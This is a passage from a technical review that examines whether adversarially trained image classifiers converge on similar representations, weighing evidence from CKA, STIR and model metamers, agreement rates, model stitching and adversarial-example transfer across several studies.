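where ‖·‖ with the subscript *F* means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of *A*ᵀ*B* measures how far one neuron of the first network varies together with one neuron of the second. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. The networks may have different numbers of neurons, but they must receive the same images.

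An equivalent formula compares images instead of neurons. For each pair of images, it multiplies the two rows of *A* entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum is large when the network represents the two images alike. These sums form an *N* by *N* table for each network, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. A high CKA means that images which lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other. Reordering the neurons or rotating the whole set of activations leaves the score unchanged, so a high CKA does not mean that any single neuron has a counterpart in the other network.

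Before CKA existed, researchers including Li, Yosinski and colleagues in *Convergent Learning* (2015) and Wang, Hu and colleagues in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) had asked whether different initialisations lead to the same representation. Using CKA, Kornblith and colleagues found that the same layer in two networks of one architecture learns highly similar representations, and Nanda and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.967 between two standard networks on CIFAR-10. But Ding, Denain and Steinhardt pointed out in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (2021) that widely used similarity scores disagree on this question, so a score other than CKA might give a different result from the 0.967 baseline.

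### What else moves the score

A single unusual image can make two neurons look similar under CKA even if they are unrelated on every other image. When each network has one neuron, CKA is the square of the correlation between the two neurons. Suppose the neurons are unrelated on 99 of 100 images, where each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and both output 30 on the last image. Their correlation over all 100 images is 0.9, so CKA is 0.81.

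In larger networks, the directions in which activations vary most dominate CKA in the same way. If one network's representation has two independent directions with standard deviations of 3 and 1, and a second network has only the larger direction, their CKA is still 0.994, even if the correct label depends entirely on the smaller one. Ding and colleagues showed a similar effect in practice, where CKA barely changes when one deletes directions that matter a lot for a network's accuracy.

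CKA can also fall when two networks don't differ in any important way. If one network's activations vary equally along two directions, and another network's activations are the same except ten times larger along one of them, CKA drops to 0.71. Yet if the second network's final-layer weights for that direction are ten times smaller, both networks give every image the same label.

The most relevant weakness of CKA here is that two networks can score highly just because they separate the same classes. If two networks classified ten classes perfectly and each mapped all images of a class to a single point, with the ten points equally far apart, their CKA would be exactly 1 even if they recognised the classes by completely different features. This is because the table of image pairs would depend only on which images share a label. Real networks move towards this extreme without reaching it. *Understanding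 Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) splits CKA into the contributions from pairs of images in the same class and from all other pairs. With ten classes, same-class pairs are only about a tenth of the total, yet they contributed a lot to the score, and more in deeper layers. High CKA near the output is therefore weak evidence of shared features, since any two accurate networks should show some similarity there.

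### CKA between robust networks

Cianfarani and colleagues compared standard and robust networks layer by layer on CIFAR-10 and two subsets of ImageNet. They trained the robust networks with ten-step PGD and the usual ℓ∞ budgets. For CIFAR-10 they used Wide ResNets, a family of architectures whose layers can have more or fewer neurons without changing the overall design.

CKA between a standard and a robust network was low, even when the two had the same architecture and training set-up. So adversarial training changes the representation itself, not just the last step from representation to label. The type of adversarial training seemed to matter less. When Cianfarani and colleagues compared a network trained against ℓ2 attacks with one trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the pattern of similarity across layers closely resembled that between two networks trained against the same attack. They also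 found very similar representations in networks trained with PGD and with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness.

Their comparison of networks with different widths fits the convergence claim less well. Robust networks of different widths had very similar early layers, but their representations varied widely in the last of the three blocks of layers. Standard networks showed the opposite trend, differing in the early layers and becoming more alike in the deeper ones. Adversarial training therefore made the deep layers of these networks less alike, as measured by CKA on ordinary photographs, and the convergence claim depends mostly on those layers.

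Clustering by class may explain part of this. Standard networks separate the classes more cleanly, which alone raises CKA in deep layers. Cianfarani and colleagues expected robust networks to get a smaller share of their CKA from same-class pairs, and they found this on CIFAR-10 and one ImageNet subset. On the other subset, robust networks got a much larger share, so the explanation can't be complete. Overfitting may also contribute. The early layers were close to their final state after ten of the 100 passes through the training data, while the deep layers of robust networks kept changing. After about 30 passes, the loss on attacked validation images began to rise, and the deep representations changed sharply. The representations researchers compare may therefore depend on when they stopped training.

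Cianfarani and colleagues also used CKA to compare layers within a single network. In a standard network, neighbouring layers form blocks, and layers within a block resemble each other more than they resemble layers outside it. As the perturbation budget ε used in training rises, the blocks fade and distant layers become more similar. The researchers interpreted this as a lack of specialisation, because the harder task leaves a network of the same size with less spare capacity. Two networks could each lose their block structure this way without becoming more similar to each other.

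In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes). They used three methods: ordinary supervised learning, contrastive learning, and a version of contrastive learning that uses labels to decide which images the network should represent alike. After standard training, CKA similarity between networks trained with different methods was low except in the lower layers. After adversarial training it was notably higher, and they concluded that adversarial training leads towards a universal set of representations whatever the method.

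The measurements don't fully support this conclusion, because Ghofrani and colleagues computed these scores on attacked images. An attack is designed to disrupt a network's activations. Cianfarani and colleagues found that in standard networks, CKA between the clean and attacked versions of the same images fell to nearly zero by the final layer. Two networks whose activations have been disrupted will look different from each other even if they represent clean images in the same way. Adversarial training prevents most of the disruption, so CKA on attacked images should rise whether or not the features have converged. Ghofrani and colleagues also presented the scores as heatmaps without numbers, so it is hard to judge how large the rise was.

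### Features that occur together

Features appear in photographs in fixed combinations, so networks that detect different features can score as similar whichever formula is used. Suppose the ear neuron and the tail neuron in Jones's example are each the only neuron in their network, and each outputs 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise. If every cat in the test photographs shows both features, the CKA between the two networks is 1.

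The same networks can also be compared on a new set of four images: one with ears and a tail, one with only a tail, one with only ears and one with neither. The tail neuron outputs (1, 1, 0, 0) and the ear neuron (1, 0, 1, 0). Subtracting the mean of ½ from each gives (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). The products of matching entries are ¼, −¼, −¼ and ¼, which add up to zero, so CKA is now 0.

Ordinary test sets lie between these extremes. If 45 of 100 photographs show both features, 45 show neither, five show only ears and five show only a tail, CKA is 0.64. Any similarity score based on correlations across photographs has this problem, even if it allows for nonlinear relationships.

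Model metamers can supply a balanced set like the four images above, even when researchers don't know in advance which features to separate. Suppose the tail network is the reference, and researchers make metamers for two photographs of cats and two of other animals, starting each from an unrelated picture. The first two metamers end up with a tail and the other two without one, so the tail neuron outputs (1, 1, 0, 0). Whether a metamer has ears depends on its starting picture. If one starting picture in each pair had ears, the ear neuron outputs (1, 0, 1, 0), and CKA drops from 1 to 0.

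The procedure works only if whatever remains of the starting image is unrelated to the target. Jones always starts from an image of a different class. With two classes, cats and toucans, every toucan target would start from a cat and keep its ears, while every cat target would start from a toucan and have no ears. The ear neuron would then output the exact opposite of the tail neuron, and CKA would again be 1 because it ignores the sign of a correlation. With ten equally common classes, this effect adds only about 0.01 to CKA, and with ImageNet's thousand classes it is negligible.

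Nanda and colleagues start from random pixels instead, drawing each value independently between 0 and 255. Noise contains no leftover objects, but it is unlike the training images, and a network's activations may change unpredictably if some of it remains in the image. Jones's code starts from a photograph of the wrong class and takes 2,000 steps with practically no limit on how much the image can change. The photograph is more like the training images, but it may contain a complete object that leads the second network to predict another label. Scores from the two kinds of starting image are therefore not directly comparable.

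The two groups also do different things with the finished metamers. Write *m₁* for the reference network, *m₂* for the other, *X* for the photographs and *X′* for metamers with *m₁*(*X′*) ≈ *m₁*(*X*). Nanda and colleagues compare the second network with itself:

$$\text{STIR}(m_2\mid m_1)=\frac1k\sum_{X'}\text{CKA}\big(m_2(X),\,m_2(X')\big)$$

STIR stands for "similarity through inverted representations", and *k* is the number of batches in the average. Jones instead compares the two networks on the same metamers, using CKA(*m₁*(*X′*), *m₂*(*X′*)). The two scores can differ, although he describes them as the same metric. Suppose the reference network uses both ears and tails, the second network uses only ears, and the two features vary independently and equally. The metamers keep the ears, so the second network's activations stay the same and STIR is 1. Jones's score is 0.71, because the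 second network lacks half of what the reference represents.

STIR is designed to depend on which network serves as the reference. A network that gave the same output for every image would have all the invariances of any other network, but the other network would lack some of its invariances. A symmetric score such as ordinary CKA cannot capture that difference.

### Networks that differ only in their initial weights

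Nanda and colleagues also ran the cleanest test of initialisation. They trained pairs of ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, and the two networks in each pair differed only in their random starting weights. ResNet18 has 18 layers and residual connections, which add the input of a group of layers to its output. The robust networks had adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 1. The scores below are averages over five runs, computed from the penultimate layer on 1,000 randomly chosen training images. Cells with two values show the score with each network in the pair as the reference.

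| Networks | CKA on photographs | STIR | Same label on metamers | Worst-case STIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both standard | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 52.1% and 34.7% | 0.085 and 0.064 |
| Both robust | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 89.1% and 90.1% | 0.096 and 0.078 |
| Standard reference, robust second network | 0.536 | 0.405 | 14.0% | 0.054 |
| Robust reference, standard second network | 0.536 | 0.509 | 55.5% | 0.070 |

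On photographs, two standard networks are slightly more alike than two robust ones. On metamers, the standard pair's similarity drops to about 0.6, while the robust pair's stays at 0.93 or higher. The fourth column provides a check that doesn't involve CKA, the share of metamers to which the second network assigns the same label as the reference. Two robust networks agree on about 90% of metamers, and two standard networks on about half or a third. Since the labels support the same conclusion, the weaknesses of CKA described above cannot have produced the main result. But because of those weaknesses, a few strong directions or the clustering of images by class could account for most of a STIR of 0.93, so the two robust networks may still differ in weaker features.

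Two robust networks evidently have a higher STIR because they are insensitive to the same changes. General insensitivity could also raise STIR, since adversarial training makes a network react less to many kinds of change, and a network that reacted to very little would get a high STIR with any reference. But the third row of the table is evidence against this explanation. On metamers from a standard reference, the robust network's STIR is only 0.405, lower than between two standard networks, and it agrees with the reference on 14% of labels, when guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

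The last column comes from a harder test. Here Nanda and colleagues searched for images that keep the reference network's activations fixed while changing the second network's as much as possible:

$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert m_1(x')-m_1(x)\rVert_2-\lVert m_2(x')-m_2(x)\rVert_2$$

STIR on these images was below 0.1 for every pair, robust or not. Two robust networks therefore still differ in what they ignore, and an optimiser can find these differences. The search has no perturbation budget, so it can reach images far from anything that adversarial training covers. Nanda and colleagues considered this score too pessimistic to be useful for comparing networks and based the rest of their work on ordinary metamers. That is reasonable for measuring how similar two networks usually are, but anyone applying findings from one robust network to another needs to know that exceptions exist and are easy to construct.

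A related test started from a photograph and measured how far its pixels had to move before two networks' representations diverged. The average ℓ2 distance was about 8.6 for the pair of standard networks and 16 to 17 for the pair of robust networks. The researchers took this as support for STIR, but it is weaker support than it seems, because changing a robust network's activations takes larger changes to the pixels. The distance should therefore grow even if two robust networks had unrelated features.

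### Layers, datasets and training losses

The difference between standard and robust pairs grows with depth. Nanda and colleagues found that shared invariance in standard networks that differ only in initialisation was high in the first layers and declined steadily towards the output, while in robust networks it was almost equally high throughout. They obtained the same result with the deeper ResNet34 and with VGG16 and VGG19, older designs without residual connections.

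This result may be compatible with the finding of Cianfarani and colleagues that robust networks of different widths diverge in their deepest layers, because the two scores measure different things. Suppose two networks respond only to ears and tails, but one gives ears ten times more weight. Both ignore exactly the same changes, so STIR is 1, while CKA on photographs is 0.71 if ears and tails vary independently and by the same amount. Robust networks could well use the same features but represent them with different strengths. Cianfarani and colleagues also varied the width and used another type of budget, so these two studies alone can't show how much of the difference comes from the score.

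Adversarial training also made networks trained on different images more alike. Nanda and colleagues compared a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CIFAR-100. With standard training, the first layers shared more invariance than the later ones. Adversarial training raised shared invariance substantially at every layer, although the two networks had learned different classes. This suggests that part of the convergence comes from the constraint that adversarial training imposes and not from the labels.

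Similarity also depends on the amount of training data. Nanda and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on 5,000 images, then on 10,000, and so on up to 45,000, and computed STIR between each network and the one before it. With both standard and adversarial training, STIR rose with each addition at first and then levelled off. Comparing networks trained on little data could therefore underestimate how much they would share if trained on more.

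Networks with similar accuracy under attack can still learn different representations if they were made robust by different methods. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet18 with ordinary adversarial training, with TRADES, and with MART, which treats misclassified images differently. The three networks had similar clean and robust accuracy, but the shared invariance between them was mostly around 0.5. That is far below the 0.93 for two networks trained with the same method, and no higher than the figure for two standard networks.

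Of Nanda and colleagues' results, this one poses the most serious difficulty for the modified universality hypothesis, because the hypothesis attributes the convergence to robustness in general. The finding is less firm than the one about initialisation. With VGG16 the scores were much higher, although networks trained with ordinary adversarial training and with MART still shared less than the other pairs. Nanda and colleagues also give two values, 0.1 and 1.0, for the setting that controls how strongly TRADES and MART favour robustness, so it is not clear which networks they compared. Cianfarani and colleagues, using CKA on photographs, found that TRADES and ordinary adversarial training led to very similar representations. However, CKA is high for almost any pair of networks trained in similar ways, so it might not have detected the difference.

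### Networks with different architectures

Networks with different architectures also have different initial weights, so comparing them tests the effects of both differences at once. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet18, ResNet34, VGG16 and VGG19 on CIFAR-10 with two random initialisations each. With standard training, shared invariance was high between the two ResNets but lower between the ResNets and the VGG networks. With adversarial training, it was high even across the two families. CKA was high for all pairs trained in the same way, so it did not reflect this increase.

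They also noticed that scores were higher when a ResNet was the reference. They tentatively suggest that this is because early layers are the most similar across networks, and residual connections carry those layers' output forward to the penultimate layer. If so, some of the similarity between two ResNets comes from their architecture rather than from what they learned.

Jones and colleagues computed CKA between every pair of nine architectures trained on ImageNet, first on photographs from the validation set and then on metamers. The average was 0.67 on photographs and much lower on metamers, so a good part of the similarity on photographs came from features that occur together in photographs rather than from features the networks shared. Similarity rose with robustness, which researchers control through the training budget ε. Several scores not based on metamers rose too, so the result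 does not depend on one measure. This rise is the main evidence for the modified universality hypothesis. Klabunde and colleagues later confirmed the high similarity in specific settings but found that it varied between datasets.

Both groups found that robust networks resemble each other across architectures, but they disagree about how robust networks relate to standard ones. Jones reports that making a network more robust increased its similarity to every other architecture, including standard ones. Nanda and colleagues found that shared invariance dropped whenever only one of the two networks was robust, falling even below the level for two standard networks.

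The size of the budget might explain this. An ℓ2 budget of 1 on a CIFAR-10 image, spread evenly over its 3,072 values, changes each by about 4.6/255, more than twice as much as a budget of 3 does on ImageNet. A weak constraint might mainly remove faults specific to individual networks, while a strong one might also remove features that standard networks share. This would fit Springer and colleagues' suggestion that slightly robust networks are the most useful for understanding other networks. Nanda and colleagues' data only partly support this explanation. They trained one network with a weaker, one-step attack, which gave it 34.6% robust accuracy instead of 51.5%. Its CKA with a standard network was higher (0.64 compared with 0.56), but STIR was no higher in either direction.

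### The asymmetry between robust and standard networks

Jones and colleagues found that a robust network of any architecture overlaps asymmetrically with standard networks of many architectures, and concluded that the two kinds of network have highly entangled representations. The table above shows the same kind of asymmetry for CIFAR-10, where a standard network agreed with a robust reference on 55.5% of labels but a robust network agreed with a standard reference on only 14%. The asymmetry also appears between two robust networks. Nanda and colleagues measured a STIR of 0.93 for the network trained with the one-step attack when the more robust network was the reference, and 0.86 in the opposite direction.

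They suggested that robust networks have a "superior" set of invariances and lack the bad ones that standard training produces. The distinction between features and bugs allows a more specific explanation. Suppose a standard network and a robust network each have a neuron that detects cat ears. To activate the robust network's neuron, gradient descent has to produce something like an ear, which will usually activate the standard network's neuron too. But a faint pattern that works only on the standard network may be enough to activate that network's neuron, as in Nakkiran's attacks. Gradient descent will tend to find that pattern first because it requires smaller changes to the pixels. The resulting metamer contains no ear, and the robust network does not respond to it.

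If this account is right, two standard networks could rely on the same features and still have a low STIR score. Jones and colleagues interpreted the low scores as evidence that standard networks rely on different features, because they assumed that a metamer keeps only the features its network uses. The two standard networks in this example might both rely on ears in every photograph of a cat, and their metamers would still fail to transfer, because each metamer activates the ear neuron through a fault that the other network doesn't share. Low STIR shows that the networks can respond to different patterns, but not whether they do so on photographs.

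The high scores for robust networks show that one robust network's metamers mostly contain patterns that another also responds to. An accidental fault of one network would not transfer in this way. The increase from about 0.6 to 0.93 could mean that adversarial training made the networks' features converge, that it removed faults which had hidden features they already shared, or both. To separate these possibilities, researchers could make metamers for a standard network while excluding patterns that work only on that network, for instance by matching the activations of several separately trained networks at once. If these metamers transferred well to a standard network not used to make them, that would mean the features were largely shared before adversarial training.

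## Comparing the behaviour of robust networks

Two networks can represent photographs in much the same way and still label them differently, because each has its own last layer that turns representations into class scores. The simplest measure of behaviour is the agreement rate, the share of images to which both networks give the same label, right or wrong. Klabunde and colleagues found that agreement on ordinary photographs falls as the perturbation budget ε used in training increases, whereas it should rise if robust networks converge on one solution.

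### Similarity and agreement at five budgets

Klabunde and colleagues studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They used ℓ2 budgets of 0 (standard training), 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3. On CIFAR-10 they stopped at 1 because its images are small. They compared only networks with the same budget and the same training data, and took the representations from the penultimate layer.

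The study's appendix lists only one network for each architecture and budget. Every pair therefore differs in architecture as well as in initial weights, so the study can't show how closely two robust networks with the same architecture agree.

Because CKA has known weaknesses, they added three other scores. Orthogonal Procrustes centres two representations *R* and *R′*, scales them to the same overall size, and finds the rotation or reflection *Q* that brings them closest together. The remaining distance is

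$$\min_{Q}\,\lVert RQ-R'\rVert_F$$

Jaccard similarity compares only near neighbours. For each image, it takes the ten images that each network represents most similarly to that image, and divides the number on both lists by the number on at least one. If the lists share five images, the score is 5/15, or 0.33. Representation topology divergence compares the shapes of the two networks' sets of points, for instance how the points group into clusters at different distances.

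| Training data | Architectures | Largest ε | Similarity on photographs as ε rises | Similarity on metamers as ε rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 7 | 3 | Rises | Rises |
| ImageNet100 (100 of the ImageNet classes) | 4 | 3 | Significant trend in Jaccard only | Rises |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 1 | Significant trend in Jaccard only | Rises |

The ImageNet results confirm the main finding of Jones and colleagues and show that it doesn't depend on CKA, although similarity was lower on some of the other scores. The other two datasets are only weak evidence against a general rule. Four architectures give only six pairs at each budget, and similarity on ImageNet100 was high at every budget, so it had little room to rise. On CIFAR-10 similarity was lower, but the networks varied widely in quality, which could hide a trend. At ε = 1 their clean accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 86.1%, and even the standard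 networks ranged from 81.5% to 94.2%. Still, Nanda and colleagues' better-matched pairs on CIFAR-10 didn't become more alike on photographs either.

Agreement on photographs fell as ε rose. Klabunde and colleagues also compared the networks' class probabilities using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two networks assign the same probability to every class. The networks didn't become more alike by this measure either, and its variation between pairs grew. On metamers, however, networks became more alike by both measures, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10.

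The rise in metamer scores with ε is real, but it starts from a level that the method lowers. Klabunde and colleagues changed each starting image in only three steps, where Jones's code takes 2,000. For standard networks the result looked almost exactly like the starting image, while for robust networks it contained visible parts of the target, such as the fins of a fish. A second network given a standard network's metamer will therefore tend to label the starting image, so disagreement between the two networks is almost guaranteed.

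### How much of the disagreement comes from lower accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes on clean images, and this alone can reduce how often they agree. If errors are independent, two networks that are each 76% accurate are both right on about 58% of images (0.76²), while two that are each 58% accurate are both right on only about 34% (0.58²). Images that both networks get wrong add little to agreement, because ImageNet has 999 wrong labels for each image and the networks would rarely give the same one by chance.

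The ImageNet networks of Klabunde and colleagues had an average clean accuracy of 75.6% at ε = 0 and 63.0% at ε = 3. If errors were independent, the share of images that two networks both get right would fall from 57% to 40%. Actual agreement should be higher, since some photographs are hard for every network. It is therefore useful to measure how much of the gap between chance agreement and full agreement a pair closes. If agreement fell from 80% to 72%, for example, the pair would close (80 − 57)/(100 − 57), or 53%, of the gap at the higher accuracy and (72 − 40)/(100 − 40), also 53%, at the lower. The eight-point drop would then be due entirely to the lower accuracy.

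Klabunde and colleagues took up a narrower version of this objection in their appendix, that differences in accuracy between networks force them to disagree. For two networks with accuracies *a₁* and *a₂*, agreement must lie within

$$a_1+a_2-1\;\le\;\text{agreement}\;\le\;1-\lvert a_1-a_2\rvert$$

At ε = 3, the ResNet-18 had 53.1% accuracy and the largest Wide ResNet 69.7%, so the two could agree on at most 83.4% of images. The standard versions could agree on up to 91.9%. The observed agreement was not close to these limits, so the robust networks could have agreed more often.

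But the lower limit falls much further than the upper one, from 47.7% to 22.8% for the same two architectures. Agreement rises with ε when measured as a position between the two limits, as Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix. They give this little weight because the lower limit describes an unlikely case, in which the networks share as few correct answers as possible and never make the same mistake. This is reasonable, but the appendix shows only that unequal accuracy does not force the decline. Lower accuracy could still produce most of it.

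Uneven training may also have contributed at the middle budgets. The DenseNet-161 trained on ImageNet with ε = 1 had a clean accuracy of 60.1% and a robust accuracy of 13.3%, while the one trained with ε = 3 had 66.1% and 62.7%. A larger budget should not normally improve clean accuracy, so the ε = 1 network probably trained badly. It is in six of the 21 pairs at that budget.

The strict form of the modified universality hypothesis still fails. Two networks that had learned the same function would make the same mistakes, so they would agree on every image however inaccurate they were. Robust networks with different architectures clearly don't. However, the falling rate of agreement does not show that adversarial training makes their behaviour diverge in some way beyond making each network less accurate.

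### Looking for the cause in the last layer

Klabunde and colleagues looked for another cause of the disagreement, using the ImageNet networks with ε = 3. An overall similarity score could hide very similar representations for images on which two networks agree and very different ones for the rest, so they scored the two groups separately. The images on which the networks disagreed had more similar representations on CKA, Procrustes and the topological score. Jaccard similarity was slightly lower for these images, by less than one neighbour in ten.

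Two networks can represent an image similarly and still label it differently. A photograph that could be a husky or a wolf lies near the border between two classes, where a minute difference in representation is enough to change the label. The size of each group of images also affects the similarity scores. With only two images, linear CKA is exactly 1 for any two networks that tell them apart, because each centred representation is two opposite points. The same holds for Procrustes, and the effect fades only gradually as images are added. If the networks disagree on fewer images than they agree on, the effect raises the score more for the images they disagree on. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that a large drop in similarity explains the conflicting labels.

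Klabunde and colleagues then tested the remaining part, the last layer. They replaced it in each robust network with a new linear classifier with random weights, and trained only this classifier for 30 passes through the ordinary ImageNet training set. The networks with new classifiers agreed with each other more than the original robust networks or the standard networks did. Pairs that included ResNet-18 were an exception, because its new classifier performed poorly.

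The retraining somewhat reduced clean accuracy and robustness. Lower accuracy would normally reduce agreement, so better predictions can't explain why agreement rose. This is the study's best evidence that accuracy alone doesn't determine how much robust networks agree.

Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original classifiers had too little time to converge, because the layers below them settle late in training. That may be right, but retraining also switched the training data from attacked images to unaltered ones. Training a linear classifier on a fixed representation is also an easier problem, without the many separate solutions of a deep network, so similar representations should lead to similar classifiers. Standard networks might also agree more if their classifiers were retrained in the same way, and that comparison is needed to tell how much of the gain depends on robustness.

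These results suggest that findings about one robust network's representation may carry over to another robust network, but findings about its labels do not. How well findings carry over varies with the data, and not only in adversarially trained networks. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that the link between how similarly vision models represent images and how similarly they perform a task depends on the dataset, and is strongest for single-domain datasets.

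### Joining the front of one network to the end of another

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers take the first *i* layers of a network *f*, called the front, and the layers after layer *j* of a network *g*, called the end, and join them with a small stitching layer *T*:

$$h = g_{>j}\circ T\circ f_{\le i}$$

The weights of *f* and *g* stay fixed, and only *T* is trained. At each position in the image, *T* replaces the front's activations with weighted sums of them plus constants, using the same weights everywhere. It can reorder or mix neurons, but it is too simple to do much recognition itself. If *h* classifies well, the front's representation contains the information the end uses, in a form that a linear map can convert.

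*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two ways to fit *T*. Task loss matching trains *T* so that the stitched network gives the right output. Direct matching trains *T* to produce activations similar to those *g* would have computed at that point from the same image, without using the stitched network's output.

*On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2023) used task loss matching to join ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 after each of their eight blocks. One standard network had 90.7% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. Two robust networks, trained with different methods, had clean accuracies of 84.6% and 80.2% and robust accuracies of 56.7% and 52.1% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The attack was a faster and slightly weaker version of AutoAttack.

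When Balogh and Jelasity trained *T* on clean images, the stitched networks kept their clean accuracy at every layer, whichever networks were joined, but usually lost their robust accuracy. Those with a standard front had none left when joined after the first few layers, and even two robust networks lost it when joined in their first half.

Balogh and Jelasity got nearly the same result when they used *T* to join a single robust network to itself, so that last loss does not mean that the two robust networks were incompatible. Clean accuracy rose at almost every layer and robust accuracy dropped, although only the weights of *T* had changed. Changing a very small part of a network can evidently shift it a long way from robustness towards clean accuracy.

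They therefore also trained *T* adversarially. The table gives the outcome when half of the training loss came from attacked images.

| Front | End | Joined in the early layers | Joined in the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | Clean and robust accuracy survive | Clean and robust accuracy survive |
| Standard | Robust | Clean accuracy and some robust accuracy survive | Only clean accuracy survives |
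| Robust | Standard | Robust accuracy is lost, and clean accuracy recovers only in part | Clean and robust accuracy survive |
| Standard | Standard | Robust accuracy is lost, and clean accuracy suffers | Only clean accuracy survives |

Training *T* only on attacked images made the difficult cases fail completely. The stitched network gave most images the same label, which yields about 10% accuracy under any attack when there are ten equally common classes. Two robust networks could still be stitched together successfully with this training. The pattern was similar with three other architectures and on three simpler datasets (two of digits and one of clothing).

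The third row shows a surprising result: the last layers of a non-robust network can replace those of a robust one. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to the way deep layers of any classifier gather images into one cluster per class, so *T* only has to map ten clusters to ten locations. To test this, they joined a CIFAR-10 network, which classifies animals and vehicles, to one trained to read the digits in house numbers, and the last layers were still interchangeable. Success near the output is therefore little evidence that two networks share features.

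The middle layers are more informative because the clusters have not yet formed there. Two robust networks can be joined at those layers without losing robust accuracy, but a robust and a standard network cannot. Balogh and Jelasity report that the two kinds of network differ most at these layers. Their two robust networks came from different training methods, which is notable because Nanda and colleagues found little shared invariance between methods.

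### Why stitching can exaggerate similarity

The finding that robust and standard networks are compatible in clean accuracy now looks like weak evidence that they are similar. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) ran a basic check on task loss matching, using ten standard ResNet-18 networks. They tested whether it rates a layer as more similar to itself than to the other layers of its network, as any sensible score should. CKA and direct matching passed every time, but task loss matching passed in only 63.75% of cases. For small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, task loss matching passed in 24.17% of cases.

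Their proposed explanation is that *T* learns to produce activations that trigger the right label but are unlike any the end network receives from real images. Adversarial examples pose the same kind of problem, but in the input image rather than in the activations. If this explanation is right, high accuracy after stitching may show only that *T* can easily steer the end network to the right label.

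Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, demonstrate the problem with a network trained on CIFAR-10 images to which they had added coloured pixels that indicated the class. The network learned to rely on the pixels and did only slightly better than chance on ordinary images. Yet stitching it to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the deep layers gave high similarity on images with the pixels. Direct matching also gave a misleading result, so the fault is not confined to stitching trained on the task.

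Their remedy is to fit *T* on model metamers of the front network and test the result on ordinary images. The front network responds to a metamer as it does to the original image, but *T* now has to reproduce the end network's response to the metamer. If the end network responds differently to the metamer and the original, *T* learns the wrong mapping, and the stitched network does badly on ordinary images. With this change, the similarity between the pixel-reading network and the ordinary network fell to chance.

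Athanasiadis and colleagues then compared two standard and two robust ResNet-18 networks. The networks in each pair differed only in their initial weights. They scored each stitched network by how closely its class probabilities matched those of the intact end network. When they fitted *T* on clean photographs, robust and standard networks looked alike. When they fitted it on metamers, the two types differed greatly, and the two robust networks were consistently more alike than any other combination. Robust networks were also more alike than standard ones in tests with VGG-16, with vision transformers, and on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet.

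This compares different initialisations, which Klabunde and colleagues do not, and it supports convergence with a test of function as well as geometry. It has the usual weakness of comparisons based on metamers, though, because faults specific to a standard network could spoil the fit of *T* even if both networks use the same features on photographs. Athanasiadis and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has an independent standard of functional similarity to check the scores against.

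In both the stitching and the retrained-classifier experiments, robust networks behave alike once researchers train a linear map on top of a fixed representation. This does not mean that the original networks give the same labels. Robust networks seem to hold much of the same information but use it differently. Tests on photographs also somewhat understate this difference, since researchers can construct images that two robust networks confidently assign to different classes.

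### Transfer of adversarial examples

Two networks also behave alike when adversarial examples transfer from one to the other. This suggests that both respond to the same pattern in the alteration.

*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that models tended to have more similar representations when their training data or their tasks overlapped more. This association was clear in image and text classifiers and weaker in models that generate text. Among vision models, adversarial examples transferred more easily between models with more similar representations.

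The last result is an association that a common cause could explain. Two networks trained on the same photographs for the same task can learn the same non-robust features. This would make their representations more alike and leave them vulnerable to the same alterations, without the similarity itself causing the transfer. The study examined overlap in data and tasks, so its result can't simply be extended to similarity that comes from adversarial training.

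Adversarial training complicates the measurement because it makes the second network harder to fool by any means. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ experiment, ordinary attacks fooled a newly trained standard network 52.1% of the time, roughly half as often as they fooled their target. The main CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues loses 41.5 percentage points of accuracy to a direct attack of twenty steps. If attacks computed on another robust network lowered its accuracy by 25 points, that would be less than half of Nakkiran's figure but 60% of the direct attack's effect. Robust networks would then seem to have less in common than standard ones when judged by raw transfer rates, but more in common when judged by the share of the direct attack's effect that transferred.

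Transfer also provides little evidence about robust features, because a small alteration cannot reverse them. High transfer between two standard networks is evidence that they share non-robust features. Two networks that recognised cats by the same ears and tails could still have low transfer if their remaining weaknesses differed. For robust networks, transfer mostly measures whether they share the weaknesses that adversarial training failed to remove. If they do, convergence has a practical drawback, because an alteration that defeats one robust network would be more likely to defeat the others.

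## Gradients and images synthesised from robust networks

Networks can resemble each other without resembling people, so the claim about human perception needs separate evidence. In the earliest work, researchers computed images from a network and judged by eye whether they resembled anything. Robust networks produce far more recognisable images than standard ones, and several groups have tried to explain why. In most of this work, only the researchers themselves judged the images.

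### Gradient maps and large adversarial changes

The input gradient that PGD follows contains one number for each pixel value, so it can be displayed as a map of what the network is most sensitive to. Tsipras and colleagues made such maps for networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, only clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest for display. The maps of standard networks looked like noise, while the largest values in the maps of robust networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object.

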